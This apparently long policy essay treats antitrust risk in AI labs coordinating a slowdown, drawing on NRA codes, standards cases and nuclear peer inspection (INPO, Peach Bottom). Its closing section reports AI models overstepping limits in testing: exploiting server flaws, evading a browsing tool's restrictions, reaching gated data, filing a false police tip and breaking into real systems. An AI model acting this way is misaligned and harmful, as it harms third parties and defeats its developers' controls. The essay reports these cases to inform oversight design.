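In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Court allowed an association to circulate average costs, freight rates and figures on past sales. The association's reports no longer identified individual firms, outsiders could see the statistics, and there was no proof that members discussed future prices. Its members made about 70 percent of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring, a much larger market share than that of the association that lost in 1921. The kind of information shared and its secrecy seem to have mattered more than market share. Several new justices had also joined the Court since 1921, which may partly explain the change.

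Hoover wanted associations to remain voluntary. As president in 1931, he rejected a plan from Gerard Swope, the head of General Electric, for compulsory associations that would coordinate production. Two years later, Franklin Roosevelt tried a similar plan.

### The codes of the National Recovery Administration

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 was an emergency response to the Depression. Many people blamed falling prices and wages on destructive competition, so the law let industries write "codes of fair competition" and exempted conduct under them from antitrust law. A code took effect in four steps:

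1. A trade association drafted it. The association had to represent its industry and could not restrict membership unfairly.
2. Officials of the new National Recovery Administration (NRA) negotiated over the draft, with advice from separate boards for industry, labour and consumers.
3. The NRA held a public hearing.
4. The president, or later usually the NRA's administrator, approved the code. It then bound every firm in the industry, whether or not the firm belonged to the association, and each day of violation could bring a $500 fine.

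A *code authority*, whose members often came largely from the same trade association, then ran the system. The NRA approved 557 basic codes in less than two years. Its officials could not know much about most of these industries, so they depended on the associations for facts, as a supervisor of frontier AI might.

The first code, for cotton textiles, mixed public and private purposes. It banned the employment of children under 16, set minimum wages, and limited each mill's machines to two 40-hour shifts a week. The limit on shifts helped to end night work, but it also held down output in an industry that had complained of overproduction for years. In 1934 the permitted hours fell by a quarter for several weeks, a reduction that had little to do with protecting workers.

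Other codes banned sales below cost or required firms to file their prices with the code authority. Some also imposed a waiting period before a price cut took effect, which gave competitors time to object or match it.

Large firms usually had the most influence because they dominated the associations and could spare staff to help draft the codes. A review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported in 1934 that many codes favoured large firms at the expense of small businesses. The board worked quickly and relied heavily on complaints, so its findings may be somewhat one-sided. But later historians, including Hawley, also found that business dominated the process.

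Economists have mostly found that the codes acted as cartels. Jason Taylor found that they reduced output in manufacturing. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian (2004) estimated that the New Deal's cartel and labour policies, some of which outlived the NRA, explained about 60 percent of the economy's failure to return to its earlier trend, though that number depends on their model of the economy. Gauti Eggertsson has argued that the policies instead helped recovery, because the expectation of higher prices encouraged spending during a severe deflation. Even on his account, the codes restrained competition, and the benefit came from unusual conditions that do not apply to AI.

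Compliance was poor by 1934. A firm that undercut the code price could take customers from those that obeyed, and the government could not watch every shop. In New Jersey, which had its own version of the law, a tailor went to jail for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code required 40. Barbara Alexander's research suggests that cooperation failed more often where firms had very different costs. Frontier labs differ in a similar way, since a common delay would hurt a startup with one product more than it would hurt Google.

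The scheme ended in May 1935 with *Schechter Poultry*. The Schechter brothers ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn and had been convicted of breaking the live poultry code. Their offenses included letting customers choose individual chickens and selling an unfit one. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions because Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power and the brothers' business was too local for federal regulation. The act would have expired within weeks anyway, and many businesses had already lost patience with it.

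Large oil companies in the Midwest continued to cooperate after the legal protection ended, buying surplus gasoline to support its price. They said in their defence that federal officials had known and approved. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave no immunity. Likewise, the president's support does not exempt the regular meetings promised in the Joint Commitment from antitrust law.

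The NRA is an imperfect precedent because it was meant to stop prices from falling, while the AI proposals are meant to prevent accidents and misuse. But the NRA is good evidence of what an industry may do when it drafts binding rules, has an antitrust exemption and knows more than its supervisor.

### Standards used against a rival

A standards body can also harm competition even when most of its members have done nothing wrong. In the 1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling a new kind of device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. A vice president of its main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, sat on the relevant subcommittee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Most states had written the society's boiler code into law.

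The vice president and the subcommittee's chairman helped plan a letter asking whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code. The chairman then prepared the reply, which the society sent under its own name. The reply implied such a device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The officers had spoken with the society's authority, and the Court thought liability would push it to supervise them better.

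Members can do much the same through an ordinary vote. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a plastic-pipe maker to hold the leading steel company liable, even though the steel companies had broken none of the association's rules.

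Carmakers are a closer comparison for an agreement about the pace of technology. From the 1950s the large American manufacturers shared research on pollution controls through their trade association. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of also agreeing not to compete in developing these controls and to install them only on dates that all had accepted. The companies denied this and settled without admitting liability, so no court tested the evidence. Still, the accusation shows how cooperation on a real public problem could let every firm move slowly with less risk of falling behind its rivals.

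### Sorting the rules an AI body might adopt

The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to. The table runs from the least risky kind of rule to the most.

| Rule | Main danger to competition | Way to reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Established labs choose tests that rivals will fail for irrelevant reasons | Open drafting, published reasons and a right of appeal |
| Incident reporting | Labs learn about one another's customers, plans or release dates | A neutral body removes commercial details |
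| Minimum testing periods | Every lab releases later, even if the tests take less time | The wait ends when the tests do |
| Agreed delays in training or release | Labs directly limit what they produce | A law sets the delay |

Shared test methods are the easiest common rules to defend, because customers can compare models and labs can still compete to do better. The danger is that a test could wrongly label a competitor's product unsafe, as an interpretation of the boiler code did in *Hydrolevel*. For instance, if a standard required developers to monitor every use of their models, every open-weight model would fail, including those too weak to be dangerous.

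A 2004 federal law gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge their standard-setting under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in advance pays actual instead of triple damages. The companies that take part don't get the same protection. To qualify, the body must be open, balance different interests and allow appeals. SAFA, as its planners described it in September, would probably need more open procedures.

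Incident reports raise the same issue as the two lumber cases. Sharing only anonymous averages, as in *Maple Flooring*, would be safest legally but almost useless for security, because a lab that discovers a new way to steal a model has to describe it exactly and quickly. The association could circulate those technical details while leaving out customers, prices and planned release dates. Some technical information would be hard to separate from commercial information, since a report that a model escaped its test environment also reveals that the lab has a model capable of doing so.

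A minimum testing period is riskier because it directly affects when products reach the market. Hassabis's proposal to submit models at least 30 days before release is easier to justify if the tests take 30 days. If a lab could finish testing in ten days and still had to wait, the other 20 days would need a separate justification. But a fixed period puts testers under less pressure to hurry. A reasonable compromise might guarantee testers enough time but let them finish early.

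An agreed delay carries the most legal risk, though the risk depends heavily on its design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other labs learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and reduced it. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, because section 1 requires an agreement, but if the labs sign a contract to pause, a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it *per se*.

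In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work. So a lab that had fallen behind might not mind failing if that halted the leaders.

Labs want a pause to include firm commitments, checks on one another and penalties for cheating, since otherwise each will suspect the others of continuing in secret. These features would make the pause more effective, but they are also evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to prove illegal.

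### The proposals to pace the frontier

By mid-2026 several labs were openly discussing a slowdown. Felstead reports that the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said the company expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its main concern was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 lab employees, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that it might be necessary to pace development while society prepared.

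Amodei made a fuller proposal in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarized it in three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry governing the pace of AI together, and coordination with China on safety. Amodei also asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought governments only had to permit those discussions, not take part in them. Altman agreed that labs should pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

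Within a week, on September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paid subscribers. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. They treated Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

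The plaintiffs did not allege that the safety concerns were fake, and after the engineers' case they may not need to. But their evidence of an agreement looks weak. Antitrust law generally protects companies that ask the government for a policy, even jointly and for selfish reasons, and Amodei's essay was partly such a request. Lehane's statement helps their case more, but working together on safety tests is not the same as agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received worse products as a result of the agreement.

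In November Amodei moved further towards legislation by proposing a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and the pace of frontier development more generally. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) reports that the speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company can lawfully take such steps alone if they are not part of a bargain with its rivals.

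Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI altogether. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's position does not go far enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. A private agreement among American labs would be legally risky and, if Lifland is right, also too short to solve the problem.

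### Who gains from a slower pace

Critics suspect that a company near the front of the race has selfish reasons to slow it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. The Washington Examiner claims in the headline of *Anthropic Armageddon* that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

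David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In August he had objected to what he called "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences. According to Fortune (2026), he expected long queues for testing and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. But delay is a different complaint from capture, which requires rules that help some firms against others. A queue that held up every lab equally would not do that, though it would still be bad policy.

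Anthropic defends its proposals by arguing that they mostly burden the leaders. In a company post archived by The Code, it points out that California's SB 53 exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue, and says that its preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models while developers who were behind could continue to catch up. A law that worked this way would be a poor means of protecting an incumbent. Rules would be much more suspicious if they required every developer to pass tests that only a large lab could afford, or if the slowdown also kept followers from catching up.

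Open-model developers have reason to worry about the second kind of rule. POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a post on a personal blog, accuses Amodei of wanting to regulate open-weight models while giving the large labs an antitrust waiver. The post is a polemic and offers little evidence about his motives. But the combination would be dangerous whatever anyone intended, because the labs could agree on rules while their cheapest competitors had no vote. *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* show how companies can use a safety standard against competitors.

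Thomas thinks the elected industry seats in his revised design would make it harder for a single firm to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. If most of the voters were closed labs, the seats would do less to protect open-weight developers, who would have to rely on the board's independent majority.

The labs may also be unable to sustain a cartel even if they wanted one. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, cites Mark Zuckerberg's refusal to join and the competitiveness of technology executives. A slowdown without Meta or the Chinese labs would make a weak cartel, since customers could switch to them. But even a weak cartel can do some harm, as the NRA's codes seem to have reduced output despite widespread cheating.

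### Legal protection for an agreement

The mildest solution is guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. They have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and Felstead hopes that new guidelines will explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed plan. The letter would reassure the labs but would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

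Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another objected to asking agencies to weigh safety against lost competition at all, arguing that the agencies have no expertise in safety and that advocates of other social goals might soon ask for the same treatment. The Chamber chose the experts and published only a selection of their answers, so the answers are not a reliable poll of the profession, but the arguments are reasonable.

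A statutory exemption would give the labs more certainty. An article in Lawfare suggests following the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. That model suits incident reporting well but may not cover a delay, which could reduce what the firms sell in a way that warning a rival about an attack does not. Senators also sought a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The NRA's record supports keeping any exemption narrow, whatever the companies' motives. It could cover named subjects such as biological tests, exclude prices and customers, and expire after a few years.

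Thomas's stopgap, a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, would not need a new law. Before the act protects companies from antitrust claims, the government must find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and the agreement expires unless the government renews it. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

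These conditions make the act a better safeguard than the waiver Amodei first described, under which companies could hold their discussions without governments present. But the act is meant to help the country prepare for emergencies, usually by producing or delivering more of something. An agreement on test methods could plausibly count as preparation for a cyberattack or an epidemic. Using the act for an agreement to build AI more slowly would stretch its purpose considerably, and a court might not accept it.

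Felstead would prefer that Congress order developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. Labs that obey such a law are not conspiring with one another, so most of the antitrust problem disappears. They could still lobby for a threshold that suited them, but legislators would have to approve it publicly. Felstead considers such a law the least likely option in the near term.

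An American exemption or guideline would not make an agreement between the labs legal in Europe, where they also sell their models. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only soft safe harbour it has since written for standards among competitors covers sustainability. The Commission could therefore still bring a case over a pause that the US government had approved.

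## Inspection and penalties among rival firms

Rules that survive an antitrust challenge still need somebody to check that the labs follow them. American nuclear operators have inspected one another since 1980 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has no legal power over its members. INPO is probably the best example for supporters of self-regulation, although it could not fix one plant alone and missed a serious danger at another.

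### Why the nuclear industry founded INPO

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators made the same mistake but caught it in time, with the reactor at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had recommended warning other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

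After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a panel to investigate, and the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the panel's recommendation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every American company operating a nuclear plant joined. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews and found that safety practices were appalling before the accident and improved remarkably after it. Rees gave INPO much of the credit.

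The book's title refers to the harm that an accident at one plant can do to every operator. After Three Mile Island, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new reactors for about a year and imposed new requirements on every existing plant, however well its owner had run it. People living near other reactors became more afraid of them. The operators also share the cost of an accident directly. Thomas notes that private insurers offer a nuclear plant only about $500 million of liability cover. The operators pay for the layer above that, although Thomas describes it as government insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor's owner must contribute if an accident anywhere causes more damage than the private policy covers. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now more than $150 million.

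### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO keeps its evaluations private, but the chief operating officer of Philadelphia Electric sent a set of INPO papers to the NRC (Austin 1988), and they show how an inspection works. The inspectors started from written performance objectives. One required managers and supervisors to monitor what happened at the plant and use what they learned to improve it. Under each objective, the inspectors recorded what they had seen, stated a finding and recommended a remedy. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in 1985, they found that managers spent too little time watching and coaching their staff, and recommended that managers observe the work more often.

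The objectives cover how people run the plant as well as the condition of its equipment. A team usually stays for about two weeks and includes *peer evaluators*, employees on loan from other operators. A visiting shift supervisor is harder to fool than someone from outside the industry, and may also bring good ideas back to their own plant.

The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish these ratings, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed them, plant by plant, to the industry's chief executives. A chief executive whose plant was rated 5 had to sit among peers whose businesses that plant put at risk. Plants with poor ratings get extra visits to check on their progress.

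The ratings also affect the price of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the utilities it covers, that pays for damage to plants and for replacement power. In 1984 it made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of Philadelphia Electric's policy. A mutual insurer particularly needs such reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten utilities insure one another and a wrecked reactor costs 1,000. A utility that wrecks its own reactor pays only 100, but it also pays 100 whenever one of the other nine wrecks theirs, so each has less reason to look after its own plant and more reason to worry about the others. Inspections let the insurer charge careless owners more, which restores some of the incentive lost by sharing the losses.

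INPO's other main task is to make sure that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches every plant. Operators report unusual events, and INPO's staff look for those that could happen elsewhere and send out an analysis with recommendations. Inspection teams later check whether each plant has acted on the recommendations. Without that check, a busy plant could easily file the warning and forget it.

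In a presentation at Stanford, James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO from 2005 to 2012, attributed its success to the involvement of chief executives, a concern with nuclear safety "and nothing else", support from the industry, accountability, and independence from both its members and the regulator. INPO does not lobby, because the industry has a separate association for that. An AI body that also lobbied for its members would find it harder to tell them that their safety work was poor.

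### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, was a test of how much INPO could do about a company that would not listen. In the letter that Austin forwarded, INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted more than three years of warnings. In December 1984, inspectors found clear signs of decline. They told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that managers were unwilling to confront staff over poor work, and that plant managers expected their superiors to overrule them if they tried.

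INPO returned ahead of schedule in December 1985. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the inspectors recorded 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance. Pate wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5. Philadelphia Electric's managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so Pate sent another letter. INPO made a follow-up visit in April 1986, and Pate met Everett and Austin privately about a recent mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar incidents had already happened at other plants, but Peach Bottom had not trained its operators on them.

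The NRC had no more success at this stage. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and also complained that its managers were defensive. INPO's inspectors saw some improvement that October and raised the rating to 4.

The worst problem, operators sleeping on duty, came to light in another way. In late 1986 the company placed General Electric engineers on each shift to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them and kept one away from the reactor controls. The engineers complained to the company's management without result, then went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office learned of the sleeping on March 24, 1987. A week later the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down the one reactor still running.

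People the company later interviewed described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO had done three full evaluations and a follow-up visit since late 1984 without discovering this, and the NRC's inspectors had missed it too. Much of the misconduct happened at night, and operators presumably stay awake when they know inspectors are in the building.

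After the shutdown, Everett asked INPO to form a panel of advisers from other companies, but his company did not properly consult the panel before submitting a recovery plan to the NRC. INPO told a committee of the company's directors that the plan might well win permission to restart, but that the improvements would not last because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. The NRC also refused to accept that the problems were confined to the plant. In September 1987 INPO again rated Peach Bottom a 5. When its inspectors presented more criticisms the next month, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganized.

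In December the company refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organization had "an inherent right to know the relevant facts". Austin eventually gave way, though INPO had no power to make him do so.

In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's directors. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC, all of whom could put pressure on the company in ways that INPO could not. Austin sent the letter to the NRC within three weeks and accepted that management was responsible. By the spring both he and Everett had left.

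The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for plant modifications and replacement power. The NRC's fine was $1.25 million, the largest in its history but only about half a percent of that cost. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reported that the NRC also planned to fine 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each.

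Acting alone, INPO could diagnose the trouble, repeat its warnings, embarrass the executives and appeal to the directors, but it could not close the plant. Everett and Austin could ignore it as long as the plant kept running. Once the NRC had closed the plant, INPO's opinion carried much more weight because they needed to convince outsiders that the company had changed. INPO's role went beyond helping the NRC, since it had identified the weakness at headquarters in its first warning and kept pressing for new leadership while the company was still offering a reorganization.

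### The safety record and Davis-Besse

American reactors became much more reliable after 1980. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The plants produced 56 percent of their potential output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. These figures measure reliability more than safety, but a plant that rarely trips its emergency systems is probably also safer.

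It is very hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, stationed inspectors at every plant and required better training. Operators gained experience. Several of the worst plants closed, which raised the average, and in the 1990s new electricity markets gave owners another reason to avoid shutdowns. The studies of Responsible Care could compare members with non-members, but every nuclear operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Rees's interviews give some reason to credit INPO, since they describe how it changed particular companies, but people who took part in a reform may well exaggerate its effect.

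Davis-Besse, the source of the 1977 warning, had a second narrow escape in 2002. Its owner was FirstEnergy, whose untrimmed trees led to the 2003 blackout. Reactor cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks. In early 2001, inspectors at another plant had found cracks that could let this water leak through a reactor's lid, and the NRC asked operators of similar plants to check for them. FirstEnergy wanted to delay its inspection until the next scheduled shutdown.

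NRC staff were worried enough to draft an emergency order closing the plant. According to an inspector general's report described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, senior officials held back, partly to avoid hurting the plant financially. When workers finally looked in February 2002, they found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the cooling water.

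INPO's inspectors had also missed the danger, despite two decades of experience. At Peach Bottom they had described much of the problem correctly but lacked the power to fix it. More power would not have helped at Davis-Besse if nobody had looked under the acid crust on the reactor lid. The clues included deposits that FirstEnergy had seen on the lid for years and airborne rust that clogged the plant's filters so badly that workers sometimes changed them every other day. INPO wrote a sensible set of principles for a strong safety culture only after the event.

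### Confidential ratings

Greenpeace objected in 2011 that INPO "has no public transparency" and had failed to prevent the near miss at Davis-Besse. The first complaint is plainly correct, since people living near Peach Bottom did not know that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant their lowest rating.

The usual argument for secrecy is that it makes people candid. An employee will tell a visiting colleague about a mistake more readily if it won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and an inspector can write bluntly without a lawyer softening each sentence. Ellis therefore counts confidentiality, along with tough language and numerical grades, among the things that hold members accountable. A federal appeals court gave this argument some support in 1992. It ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports that a campaign group had requested, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily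 and did not normally release such material.

The reply justifies keeping interviews and raw findings private, but it is less convincing for a bad rating that a company has ignored for two years, because further candour is of no use by then. Even INPO sought a wider audience at Peach Bottom, though it did not go public. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) describes a middle course, in which an oil industry body would give its evaluations to insurers and regulators. An AI association could do the same, and could also publish any serious finding that a lab had not addressed by a set deadline. Labs would know from the start which findings could become public, and could keep most of them private by fixing the problem.

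### Can rivals inspect each other?

In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could spend two weeks inside another for INPO without learning anything that would win customers from it. An AI body would lack this advantage, because an engineer from OpenAI could learn a great deal at Anthropic that would help OpenAI compete.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether a body like INPO could work among competitors. Its chapter *Safety is not proprietary* held up INPO as a model for the oil industry, while acknowledging that oil companies compete and guard their technology. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. The oil companies set up a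 safety centre in 2011, but they placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobbying organization, although the commission had warned against that. Competitors can apparently agree to share a safety body, but they may prefer one they find comfortable.

Thomas would have full-time enforcement staff audit the developers, and the labs would lend employees only to the committees that draft the rules. This protects trade secrets, but engineers would not learn better methods by inspecting rival labs, and that kind of learning was part of what made INPO useful. Former lab employees could supply some of the missing expertise, provided they did not return to a competitor soon afterwards.

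Peer pressure would also work differently among AI labs. A utility executive who saw another company's bad rating had good reason to want the plant fixed. A lab executive might welcome the failure of a rival's model and tell customers about it. Thomas regards this rivalry as useful because some firm will always gain from enforcing a particular rule against the others. That is a good argument for letting labs report suspected violations, but not for letting them decide cases, since in a group of a dozen they could gang up on a competitor or agree to go easy on one another.

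Insurance would probably be a weaker sanction for AI developers than it is for reactor operators. A large lab can pay for most ordinary losses itself, and no private insurer could cover a catastrophe. Thomas adds that cyber insurers struggled for decades because the data they needed were secret and soon out of date. They eventually reduced losses by requiring familiar precautions, such as installing software updates promptly. An AI insurer could similarly require developers to test dangerous models on computers with no internet connection, without having to understand how the models work.

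### Examinations and penalties for frontier developers

In Thomas's design, the examinations would cover a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. This scope is close to INPO's practice of inspecting how people run a plant as well as whether the equipment works, and it would make the system less dependent on a single set of tests before release. The rules would also apply to models that a developer uses only internally.

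Examiners of AI labs could see more than INPO could. Nobody recorded what happened in Peach Bottom's control room at night, but a lab can keep a transcript of everything its models do, and an examiner with access could review the transcripts from any night, chosen at random. The evaluators that Dario Amodei wants to place inside each company would also be there all the time, like the NRC's resident inspectors.

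Thomas also wants each developer to designate *safety officers*. Officers from all the firms would sit on a committee modelled on one at NERC, the electricity industry's standards body, and could report emerging risks directly to the association's board. An officer might need a licence from the association to sign off on a safety evaluation, and could take it to another employer.

The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom show why a direct line matters, since their complaints went nowhere until they took them outside the company. But personal licences have a weakness, because the operators were individually licensed and fined, and INPO complained that they had become scapegoats for their superiors. A safety officer who approves a model under pressure could become one too. Requiring the chief executive to sign as well would make that less likely.

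Most disputes under the plan would end in a settlement aimed at fixing the problem. If an examiner and a developer could not agree, there would be a formal decision, with the same stages of appeal as at FINRA. The penalties rise with the seriousness of the violation:

| Situation | Penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that barely passes or fails | Extra testing | The association |
| A developer that breaks the rules repeatedly | Stricter monitoring | The association |
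| A major violation | A large fine, or suspension of a released model | The supervisor |

In April, Thomas expected the association itself to suspend models and, in extreme cases, to bar a lab from operating. In the July version, the association and the government divide the work more as INPO and the NRC did. The association could still keep a model off the market until it passed the association's tests, but the government would normally be responsible for withdrawing a model that customers already used.

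Delaying a model's release may be among the heaviest penalties, although Thomas treats it as light. Philadelphia Electric lost about 200 times as much from the shutdown as from the fine, and two months of extra testing could cost a lab far more than any likely fine. Delay is therefore a strong deterrent, but an appeal that takes a year would not help a small firm. The association would need to decide borderline cases within days or weeks, and the model would have to stay unreleased in the meantime for the delay to protect anyone.

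SAFA would have far less power to penalize its members. It could refuse to certify an auditor, or tell other members that a lab had ignored its advice. INPO achieved a good deal with similar measures, but it could not get Philadelphia Electric to change until the NRC closed the plant.

### Sharing incidents between developers

Stopping a release would also come too late to prevent some accidents, because models have already caused trouble outside the lab during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing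 tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

One of them involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model reached a page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police website had marked the tip as spam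 and never forwarded it.

The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7 or 8. The police called the delay unacceptable. Of the roughly 81 days, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule that labs must report incidents within three days of discovery would have shortened the delay by about a week. To shorten the other ten weeks, the association would also have to set standards for how quickly and thoroughly labs search their own records.

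That search can miss cases. In July Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth case, from January, only while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts by computer, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside investigation had therefore helped to expose a case before the investigators reported anything.

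Other developers could have used this information. In all four cases, the same outside partner supplied the tests, and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet although Claude had been told they were simulations. Any other lab that used this partner might have had the same fault. Google had a related problem in May, when its Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Bot Mutiny reports that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, and the news came out in September. An early warning from either company could have prompted the others to check their connections, much as a warning from Davis-Besse could have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

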